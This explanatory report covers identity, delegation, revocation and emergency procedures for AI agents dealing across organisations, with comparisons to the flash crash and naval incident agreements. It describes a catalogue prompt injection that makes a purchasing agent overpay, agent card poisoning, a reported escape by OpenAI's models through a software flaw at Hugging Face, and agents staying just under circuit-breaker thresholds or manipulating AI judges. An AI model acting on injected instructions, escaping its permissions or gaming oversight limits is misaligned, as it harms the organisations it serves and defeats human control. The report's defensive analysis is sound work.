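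AP2 was designed mainly for individual shoppers, so the manager's signature shows that the manager agreed to the limits, but not that the hospital allows this manager to spend €8,000. *Provable Authority* proposes checking each agent against its organisation's own record of who may approve what, the same record that governs human staff. In one version of AP2, the key that signs for the user belongs to the company that provides the agent, so the signature alone doesn't prove that the user agreed, and the supplier has to trust that company.

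Logging in between organisations is awkward because someone normally has to register each agent with each partner first. A hospital with 20 agents and 300 suppliers would need 6,000 registrations. Under a draft internet standard that MCP already recommends, an agent instead gives a web address where the supplier can look up the agent's details and public key.

The receipts record what the hospital bought but not why. A2A lets the agent that handles a task decide which messages to keep in its history, so the hospital should save its own copy of the negotiation.

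### What does an identifier identify?

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to aircraft identifiers, which can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. If a hospital's AI purchasing agent placed absurd orders, the supplier could block that instance without blocking the whole hospital. If someone found a flaw in the underlying model, the supplier could check which other orders came from that model.

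*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for specific actions. The proposal would add agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, instead of building a new system.

| Identifier attached to | Useful for | Weakness |
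|---|---|---|
| Model | Finding every agent that shares a flaw | Thousands of unrelated organisations may use the same model |
| Running instance | Tracing one order or conversation | The owner can start a new instance with a clean record |
| Agent's account | Logging in and setting permissions | The owner can change the model or instructions behind the account |
| Principal | Knowing whom to contact about an order | It may reveal more about the principal than the other side needs |

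A supplier investigating a bad order could need all four. A2A's Agent Card gives much less. It must include the agent's name, description, version and skills, but it can omit the organisation behind the agent and has no standard field for the model.

AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, offers a stronger credential called an Agent Badge. The badge can contain the whole Agent Card and draw on a company's existing staff login system. A supplier can check it without having dealt with the hospital before. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cautions that a valid badge only shows where it came from, and that trusting the issuer is a separate decision. A fraudster who registers a web address one letter away from a real supplier's can obtain a valid certificate and sign a valid card.

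Someone can also steal a credential. MCP uses "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft internet standard, would have agents sign every request with their own key, so a stolen token would be useless without the key. AP2's open mandates already name the agent's key for a similar reason.

### Passing on part of the authority

If the hospital's agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange delivery for up to €500, the freight agent needs permission to book one delivery, but not to buy gloves. In general, each agent in a chain should have no more authority than the one before it.

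The hospital's agent could simply hand over its own token, but then the freight agent could do everything the hospital's agent can. A safer method is to exchange the token for a narrower one. OAuth has had a standard for this since 2020, and the new token can name both the principal and the agents acting for it. AGNTCY gives an example of what a token for a single task could contain:

- the person who granted the authority
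- the chain of agents
- the task's number
- the permitted action and what it applies to
- an expiry time
- the key that the agent must use

The example is only an illustration. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet and is still working out how to narrow authority at each step.

If the freight agent needs more authority, A2A lets it pause the task and ask. The hospital's agent can then pause its own task and pass the request to the manager. But A2A doesn't define what the manager's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to cancel it. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents.

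A2A requests are also hard to check automatically. An MCP request to use a tool names the tool, so a filter can stop an agent from using one that deletes records. An A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to work it out from ordinary text. AGNTCY suggests an optional field in which senders declare the operation. The receiver would treat the declaration as a further limit on the sender and never as proof of permission, because otherwise an agent could gain authority just by claiming it.

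Spending limits on individual agents don't ensure that the total stays within budget. If the hospital's agent gives three freight agents the same €500 limit, each can obey it while together they spend €1,500. A single agent can also overspend by placing two orders at once, if both are checked against the full budget. Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Unless the payment provider also keeps count, this safeguard depends on the shopping agent obeying it, even though AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker. *Provable Authority* proposes setting aside the money first and then issuing a credential that works only once.

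### Withdrawing authority

Suppose the manager cancels the purchase at 10:00 because another hospital has donated gloves. The manager's hospital may then need to block the agent in its own login system, tell the payment provider to refuse the mandate, and ask the supplier to cancel the access token.

Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. If tokens last an hour, an agent that places an order every minute could place up to 60 more orders after the hospital withdraws its permission. With five-minute tokens it could place at most five, but it would have to renew its token 12 times an hour. If the service asked the issuer about every order, it could stop the agent at once, but orders would fail whenever the issuer was offline, and the issuer would learn who the agent dealt with.

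AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but its main specification has no procedure for cancelling one early. AGNTCY's software checks an organisation's rules each time an agent tries to use a tool, so a new rule can apply from the next attempt. This works well for tools the hospital controls, but a supplier would also need to check the hospital's rules. *Provable Authority* proposes something similar, with a new check of the agent's status each time another party relies on its authority.

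### A valid order that nobody wanted

The supplier lets manufacturers write their own catalogue entries. One manufacturer hides an instruction to purchasing agents in its entry, claiming that infection rules require hospitals to choose its gloves. The hospital's agent acts on this claim and pays €7.50 a box instead of €4, so the order costs €7,500 instead of €4,000.

Every check in the hospital's purchase still succeeds. The Agent Card belongs to the supplier, the token is valid, the price matches the signed offer, and the total is below €8,000. The receipts are strong evidence that the hospital's agent ordered these gloves, and would probably help the supplier in a dispute. But they can't show that somebody tricked the agent or that the manager would have refused the order.

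*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need to forge an AP2 mandate. By manipulating what an agent reads, the attacker can get a validly signed mandate for something the user never intended. It therefore calls for a threat model that covers both the mandate and the unsigned material behind it. For *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), researchers built a version of AP2's process for purchases with a person present and attacked it with prompt injections. They conclude that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that led to it.

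The Agent Card, which an agent reads before it has agreed to anything, can also contain hostile text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) cites work on this attack, known as agent card poisoning. Signing the card doesn't prevent the attack if the signer wrote the hostile text.

The manager's limits reduce the damage. The hospital can't lose more than €8,000, and a maximum price of €5 a box would have blocked the order. But such limits only catch mistakes the manager foresaw, and a mandate that fixes the product, supplier and price leaves the agent little to do. Asking the manager to approve the final order would also help, but the manager would see a plausible product at a price within budget, not the cheaper gloves the agent passed over.

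Credentials also do little to restrain an agent that bypasses permission checks. AGNTCY argues that the July break-in at Hugging Face shows the danger of authorising an agent as a whole instead of for each task. Narrower permissions might have limited what OpenAI's models could reach with credentials they already had. But the models escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which no token had authorised them to do.

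### Who uses the protocols?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is very popular with software developers, and the project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. One developer's automated systems may download the same kit thousands of times, so this is not a count of users. Many MCP connections also stay within a single company.

The Agentic AI Foundation says that more than 150 organisations back A2A. Some already use it between companies. Huawei has made it the standard link between its phone assistant and other companies' apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to such assistants so that people can send messages and make calls through them. However, these companies chose to work together, so we can learn little from their experience about agents whose organisations have no existing relationship.

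The best available figures for that case come from *The A2A Standard* (2026) by API Evangelist, which studies how companies connect their software. API Evangelist searched a catalogue of 22,341 entries for public Agent Cards and found cards from 65 organisations. A program that followed the standard could read only ten of them. Some cards had data in the wrong format, and others were not at the standard address. API Evangelist blames the fact that nothing warns an organisation when its card is faulty. The search would have missed agents that companies share only with chosen partners, but a purchasing agent looking for an unfamiliar supplier's card today would usually find nothing it could use.

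### Who is setting standards for agent identity?

Several bodies are working on agent identity at once:

- **The Agentic AI Foundation** governs MCP and A2A, and had 247 member organisations in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).
- **The FIDO Alliance** has a group on how people can safely delegate actions to agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at its launch.
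- **The Internet Engineering Task Force**, which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, is considering drafts on looking up an agent's details and on sharing information about its authority between organisations.
- **The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

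NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies must follow many of its security rules, and their suppliers often must too. A NIST standard on delegation could therefore spread quickly. It would help most with the questions A2A leaves open: what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to cancel it.

### Should every agent carry an identifier?

The main objection to universal identifiers is that they would make people easier to track. Suppose someone's agent asks a clinic about an abortion, a charity about debt and a trade union about membership. If it shows all three the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can connect the enquiries, and a government could demand those records. Agents may also handle many small tasks that people now do anonymously, such as comparing prices, and an identifier could make those traceable too. A company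 that issues identifiers could also shut a person out of much of the internet by withdrawing theirs.

One reply is that an identifier for a running instance doesn't have to name a person and could change with every session. The issuer would know who was behind it but would reveal this only in certain cases, such as under a court order. Car number plates work in a similar way, since police can trace them but other drivers can't. This protects people from the clinic and the charity, but those people still have to trust the issuer and the courts. The issuer's records would also be a valuable target for hackers.

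Agents can also prove a fact without revealing everything about their principal. AP2 requires a shopping agent to show only the parts of an open mandate that the other side needs. But if an agent shows the same mandate to two shops, both see the same signature, so they can tell they dealt with the same customer. Single-use credentials or newer kinds of cryptographic proof would prevent this, but both make the system more complicated.

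Another reply is to require identifiers only where the stakes are high. Chan and colleagues consider them most justified when an AI system could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people. Under such a rule, someone comparing prices would not need an identifier, and the hospital would lose little privacy because its supplier needs a delivery address anyway.

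Malicious agents will avoid carrying identifiers or use stolen ones, so a legal duty to carry one would fall mainly on honest users. A supplier can protect itself without such a law by accepting orders only from agents that identify themselves, while still letting any agent read its catalogue.

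## What rules of conduct and emergency procedures would govern these interactions?

No general agreement yet sets out how AI agents from different organisations must behave towards each other, or what their owners should do when something goes wrong. Existing law covers some of this, mainly which deals are valid and who pays for a mistake. The best-tested rules for stopping programs quickly come from financial markets, where American regulators introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares after a sudden crash in 2010.

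### What an agreement would need to cover

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as driving lessons don't remove the need for traffic lights. They propose shared systems for tracing actions to whoever is responsible, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and undoing harm. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) design a market for agents under human supervision. Two companies could borrow from both papers when writing a contract, which would need to cover at least eight subjects.

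| Subject | What already exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that a party is an AI | EU duty to tell people | A duty to tell other companies' agents |
| Limits on authority and spending | Signed mandates; credit limits that American brokers must enforce | Roles that a market registers and enforces |
| Records both sides can inspect | Signed orders and receipts; each company's own logs | A shared log that nobody can secretly alter |
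| Reversible actions | Card disputes; exchange rules on mistaken trades | A standard way to undo what agents do |
| Notice of faults | Data breach laws; whatever a contract requires | Reports that agents file about each other |
| Suspension | Terms of service; "kill" controls that EU trading firms must have | A stop signal that reaches every agent working on a task |
| Settlement of disputes | Courts and arbitration | AI judges that release or block payments |
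| Liability | Contract, negligence and product liability law | Bonds, insurance as a condition of entry, and rules for groups of agents |

Disclosure laws protect people but don't cover other companies' software. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The same information could help a supplier's AI sales agent, for example by letting it prepare for hundreds of orders a minute, but the Act doesn't require anyone to provide it. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate "channel" into a service from the one people use. If a malicious instruction were spreading between agents, the service could close that channel and keep serving people. Agents that can use an ordinary website could avoid the channel, so Chan and colleagues suggest making it faster and less restricted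 than the human one.

A company generally can't get out of a contract just because no employee read it. Under the laws of nearly every American state, two programs can form a contract without any person reviewing it, and a 2005 UN convention has a similar rule for international contracts. The UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting would create an exception in countries that adopt it. When a company's system takes an action that the company could not reasonably have expected, the other party could not rely on that action if it knew or should have known this.

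Private spending limits therefore give incomplete protection. If a hospital tells its agent to spend at most €8,000 and the agent agrees to pay €20,000, the supplier can argue that it had no way of knowing about the limit. The hospital and the supplier could agree in advance that any order above €10,000 is not binding until a named employee confirms it. This would protect the hospital without revealing its agent's actual limit.

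Each company also needs access to the other's records when something goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous one, so that if anyone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next. Companies won't want to show trading partners everything their agents do. They could exchange only the codes each day, keep the full logs for at least six months, and hand over the relevant part if a dispute arises. The codes would show whether anyone had altered the logs after the exchange, but not whether the logs were complete when they were made.

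EU data protection law requires a company that handles personal data for another company to tell that company about a breach without undue delay. A contract could extend this duty to any fault that might affect the other company's agent, such as a prompt injection. Chan and colleagues propose that agents could also report incidents involving other agents. These reports may be the only way to learn about misbehaving agents that run on their owners' computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them. But an attacker could send thousands of false reports to distract investigators from a real one.

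### Undoing mistakes and paying for them

Companies can't safely assume they may reverse an obvious mistake. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led customers' accounts to buy ether from the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Singapore's courts held that it had no right to, because its terms made completed orders irreversible. They also declined to void the trades on the ground of mistake, because B2C2's programmer had not known that anyone would trade at such a price in error. The judges looked to the programmer's knowledge because the programs did exactly what their programmers had set them to do. A language model is less predictable, so courts may have to decide whose knowledge matters instead.

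Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", standard procedures for undoing an agent's actions. For example, two agents could make a deal on condition that an independent monitor will reverse it if one tricked the other with a jailbreak. Sellers may resist, because they can't plan properly if customers might undo their orders. Easy reversals could also make companies careless about supervising their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with a premium and perhaps an excess that the user pays. Some actions, such as revealing a patient's records, can't be undone. A short delay is better for these, because it gives a person time to stop them.

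An agent's owner will usually be the first target of a claim. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Dividing the blame is harder when two companies' agents cause harm together. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they provide compensation for individuals, not for companies that lose money. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Companies must therefore rely mainly on their contracts, which do little for outsiders harmed by the same mistake.

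Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm responsible without first deciding which employee was at fault. A group of agents working together could similarly count as one body for liability. But a group of agents from five companies may exist for only an hour and, unlike a firm, has no assets or registered address, so someone would have to put up money in advance to cover its liability.

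### Supervised agent markets

A supervised market would build many of these rules into the system that agents use to trade, so companies wouldn't need to negotiate them one by one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call such a market a "sandbox economy" and distinguish sealed from permeable ones. A crash in a sealed market could not harm the ordinary economy, but the agents could not buy anything useful. The researchers expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately build something else. No single company can prevent this, because the economy's permeability depends on what everyone does.

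*Distributional AGI Safety* describes how a permeable but supervised market could work:

- **Entry:** Each agent has an identity tied to a verified legal owner, a safety certificate and a registered role, such as data analyst, that determines which tools it may use.
- **Incentives:** Agents pay fees for burdening others, for example by filling a shared database with near-duplicates.
- **Monitoring:** Automated systems look for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions or a group of agents taking over most of the computing power, and human overseers can investigate and intervene.
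- **Circuit breakers:** The market first slows down individual agents or charges them more. If that fails, it can pause all non-essential activity until someone has worked out what happened.

One reason for the monitoring is that many limited agents might together become as capable as an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task people routinely do. Testing each agent alone could miss this.

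Agents would also have to deposit a bond before taking on risky work, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had been malicious or negligent. Suppose an agent's owner could gain €2,000 by cheating on a job and the overseer catches 20% of cheats. A bond deters cheating only if it is more than €2,000 ÷ 0.20 = €10,000. If the overseer also wrongly condemns 1% of honest jobs, the bond has to be more than €2,000 ÷ (0.20 − 0.01), or about €10,500, and an honest company loses about €105 per job on average. A large company could easily afford to lock up €10,500 for each job, but a small one might not be able to. Better detection would help more than bigger bonds. If the overseer caught 80% of cheats, a bond of about €2,530 would be enough.

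Other safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors may win its customers. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents, but this works only if the certificates are reliable. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without, probably because dubious websites had more to gain from having one.

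Whoever runs the market would have great power over everyone in it. A company that controlled the identity register could shut out its rivals, and a hacker who took over the circuit breakers could stop trade or disable the protections. Online marketplaces already verify sellers, hold payments and suspend accounts, so the first supervised agent markets will probably belong to large technology companies. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger of capture but do not offer a detailed solution. Spreading control among several bodies would help, though it could slow an emergency stop.

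Agents could also evade the rules. If a circuit breaker reacts to 1,000 transactions a minute, an agent can stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to keep some thresholds secret and change them. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it prevents honest companies from designing agents that stay well within the limits. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the limits on individual agents but keep the signals that reveal coordinated misconduct secret. Neither measure would stop agents from trading outside the market, unless large buyers and payment companies refused to deal with agents that did so.

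### The flash crash and automatic limits

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) describes the event in detail, partly by quoting the official report.

At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track an index of 500 large American companies. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, according to the official report, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so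 the fund's program sold even faster.

The E-mini fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2.45 pm and 28 seconds, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in it for five seconds. By then, less than 1% of the buy orders present at the start of the day remained. Buyers returned after the pause, and the price rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the fund's program kept selling until 2.51 pm, even as the price rose.

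The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3.00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. CME Group (2010) called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling or repricing mistaken trades.

In June 2010, regulators approved five-minute trading halts across all American exchanges for shares that moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In May 2012, they approved the price bands that later replaced these halts, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. Market-wide halts are older, but regulators lowered their thresholds in 2013. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the present rules.

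| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for one share | Any order to trade too far from the average price of the past five minutes (5%, 10% or 20% for most shares) | The trade can't take place |
| Pause for one share | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The index of 500 companies falls by 7% or 13% in a day, before 3.25 pm | 15-minute halt |
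| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The index falls by 20% in a day | Trading ends for the day |

The bands are the most useful idea for agents, because they block absurd trades without stopping reasonable ones. A contract between two companies could block any order more than, say, three times the usual size or 20% above the usual price. The Amazon textbook would not have reached $24 million if Amazon had applied such a band.

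Trading halts have a mixed record. Fidelity reports that market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, and warns that prices may jump when trading resumes. On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual securities caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many of these pauses affected funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders found it harder to work out what those funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts and abandoned them within a week. After a 5% fall triggered a first halt, investors rushed to sell before a second halt at 7% closed the market for the day. Thresholds set close together can therefore speed up the behaviour they are meant to prevent.

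A joint advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an organised reopening. They oppose transaction taxes because fast traders would pass the cost on to ordinary investors. Tomašev and colleagues propose very small taxes on interactions between agents, partly to prevent flash crashes, though they acknowledge the downsides. The evidence from 2010 favours pauses for sudden emergencies, but a small fee might still be useful against everyday spam, which a pause would not fix.

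### Where the comparison with exchanges fails

CME could stop trading in the E-mini instantly because every order passed through its computers. Two companies' agents may deal with each other directly, so no third party can pause them both. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that, according to the SEC's chairman, differing rules across exchanges had made the 2010 crash worse even within the American stock market. The SEC could fix that by approving common rules for all the exchanges, but no regulator has such power over agents in every country and industry.

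A crash among agents is also harder to recognise than a crash in share prices. A share has a public price, so a fall of 10% is easy to measure. Agents exchange messages about many different things, and a thousand messages an hour could be a harmful loop or a busy day. Each pair of companies would therefore need limits based on its own normal business.

Pausing trading in a share for five minutes rarely hurts anyone, but stopping an agent halfway through a task might. For example, the agent may have cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet booked the new one. Mistaken share trades were also fairly easy to cancel in 2010 because buyers and sellers did not exchange money and shares until three days later, whereas agents' actions often take effect at once.

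### Two agents in a loop

Suppose an Irish hospital group's agent buys dialysis filters from a Singapore distributor's agent. The distributor's agent warns customers whenever expected demand exceeds stock. The hospital's agent responds to each warning by doubling its order to build a reserve. Each order raises expected demand, which triggers another warning, so the agents are stuck in a loop although neither has broken a rule.

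The first order, for 100 boxes, goes out at 2.00 am in Dublin, which is 10.00 am in Singapore. Another follows every three minutes, each double the size of the last. The first eight orders total 25,500 boxes, and the ninth, at 2.24, would bring the total to 51,100, more than the distributor's whole stock of 40,000. Other hospitals would then be unable to buy any.

**Who detects it?** An automatic limit would detect the problem most reliably. If orders above a daily total of 1,000 boxes needed an employee's approval, the fourth order would trigger the limit at 2.09, when the hospital group had ordered only 700 boxes. Without a limit, people might easily miss the problem, because the hospital group's records would look like a sensible response to a shortage and the distributor's would look like strong demand. The distributor's staff would probably notice first, because the Irish staff would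 be asleep.

Each company can stop its own agent and refuse messages from the other company's agent, but it cannot switch that agent off.

| Who | What they can stop | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Its own agent | Nobody may be on duty |
| Distributor | Its own agent, and orders from the hospital group's agent | The hospital group's agent may start buying from other suppliers |
| Developer of either agent's model | That agent's access to the model | It may not know about the loop, and the agent may also be doing essential work |
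| Regulator or court | Whatever its national law allows | It is slow, and its powers may end at the border |

The companies should agree in advance that either can demand a pause without proving who is at fault. Both agents would then stop making new commitments within a minute, but deliveries that patients already depend on would continue. Each company would need a duty officer who could be reached at any hour and had authority to stop its agent. The pause could expire after four hours unless one side gave a reason to extend it, which would make it harder for a supplier to use a pause to get out of a bad deal.

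The pause also has to reach any agents helping the first one. If the hospital group's agent has asked a freight company's agent to book cargo flights, stopping the first agent won't cancel the flights. Tomašev and colleagues call for a system that tracks every task an agent has passed on, so that overseers can stop the whole chain and later restart it safely. Current protocols do only part of this. A2A, for example, has a standard request for cancelling a task, but the receiving agent can reply that the task can't be cancelled.

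Both companies should save the messages, signed orders, agents' instructions, model versions, and the stock and demand figures that each agent saw. The figures need saving because the distributor's software will have overwritten them by morning. The companies should exchange codes calculated from their logs within an hour, before either knows who is likely to be blamed.

**Who is told?** The distributor calls the hospital group's duty officer first. The companies then tell the freight company, any customers whose orders the distributor refused, and the health authorities if a shortage is possible. They contact the models' developers if the models seem to be at fault. A loop like this would not normally justify an alert between governments, but one that shut down a power grid might.

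Before restarting, the companies need to break the loop, for example by not counting orders made in response to a warning when they forecast demand. They could replay the night's messages to check that the fix works, then restart with a low daily limit.

They also have to decide what happens to the 25,500 boxes if nobody stopped the loop until after the eighth order. That order was 128 times the size of the first, so under the UN's model law, the hospital group could argue that the distributor should have known something was wrong. The distributor could reply that hospitals sometimes stock up in a shortage. An arbitrator could settle this, and most countries would enforce the decision under a 1958 convention. It would be cheaper to agree beforehand that either side may cancel any undelivered order made during a loop.

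Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI judge could decide whether an agent had met its contract, and that software would then release or block the payment. This might work for simple questions, such as whether an order exceeded a limit. It is riskier for disputes over what the distributor should have known, especially since either side's agent might try to manipulate the judge. The companies should at least be able to appeal to a person.

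### Rules for military systems

Armed forces face a similar problem when their autonomous drones or ships meet, but the consequences could be far worse. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, propose an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. They model it mainly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

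In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped into each other and made threatening manoeuvres. A 1972 agreement between the two countries governs how their ships behave but doesn't limit the size of either navy. According to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, ships must avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and use recognised signals. Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. The two sides also pass information about incidents through naval attachés and attend a yearly review.

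Naval staffs negotiated the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement in only two nine-day sessions, with little political attention, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. In 1985, the US navy secretary said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two countries had also improved for part of that time, which may explain some of the decline. Other countries copied the agreement, and European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed one.

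Horowitz and Scharre suggest similar rules for how autonomous systems behave near another country's forces. Countries could also share information about where they plan to deploy such systems, keep them out of certain disputed areas, and set up a military hotline for incidents. They could mark autonomous vehicles with lights, paint or radio signals. Rules on conduct are much easier to check than limits on software, because a country can see whether a drone keeps its distance without inspecting its software.

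The best rules would be ones that countries hurt themselves by breaking. For example, each country could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. If every country followed this rule and the systems worked properly, no autonomous ship would start a fight. However, a faulty sensor might cause a ship to treat a flare as a shot and open fire, and the other side's ship would then fire back.

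Countries will also break rules that put them at a serious disadvantage. Under the old law of naval warfare, submarines had to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack, and in the First World War their crews stopped complying. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued. According to the American defence website War on the Rocks, scenario exercises suggest such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis.

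The 1972 agreement also doesn't protect uncrewed aircraft, which matters more as armed forces buy more drones. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. A proposed autonomous incidents agreement could extend the existing protection to uncrewed aircraft. A later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests building it on the maritime talks between the United States and China.

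The proposal suits ships and aircraft better than agents on computer networks. A navy can see another country's ship and usually recognise its flag, but Hugging Face could follow an intruder's movements through its systems and still not identify the model behind them. A state could give its hacking agents a digital mark identifying their owner, but that would make them useless for spying.
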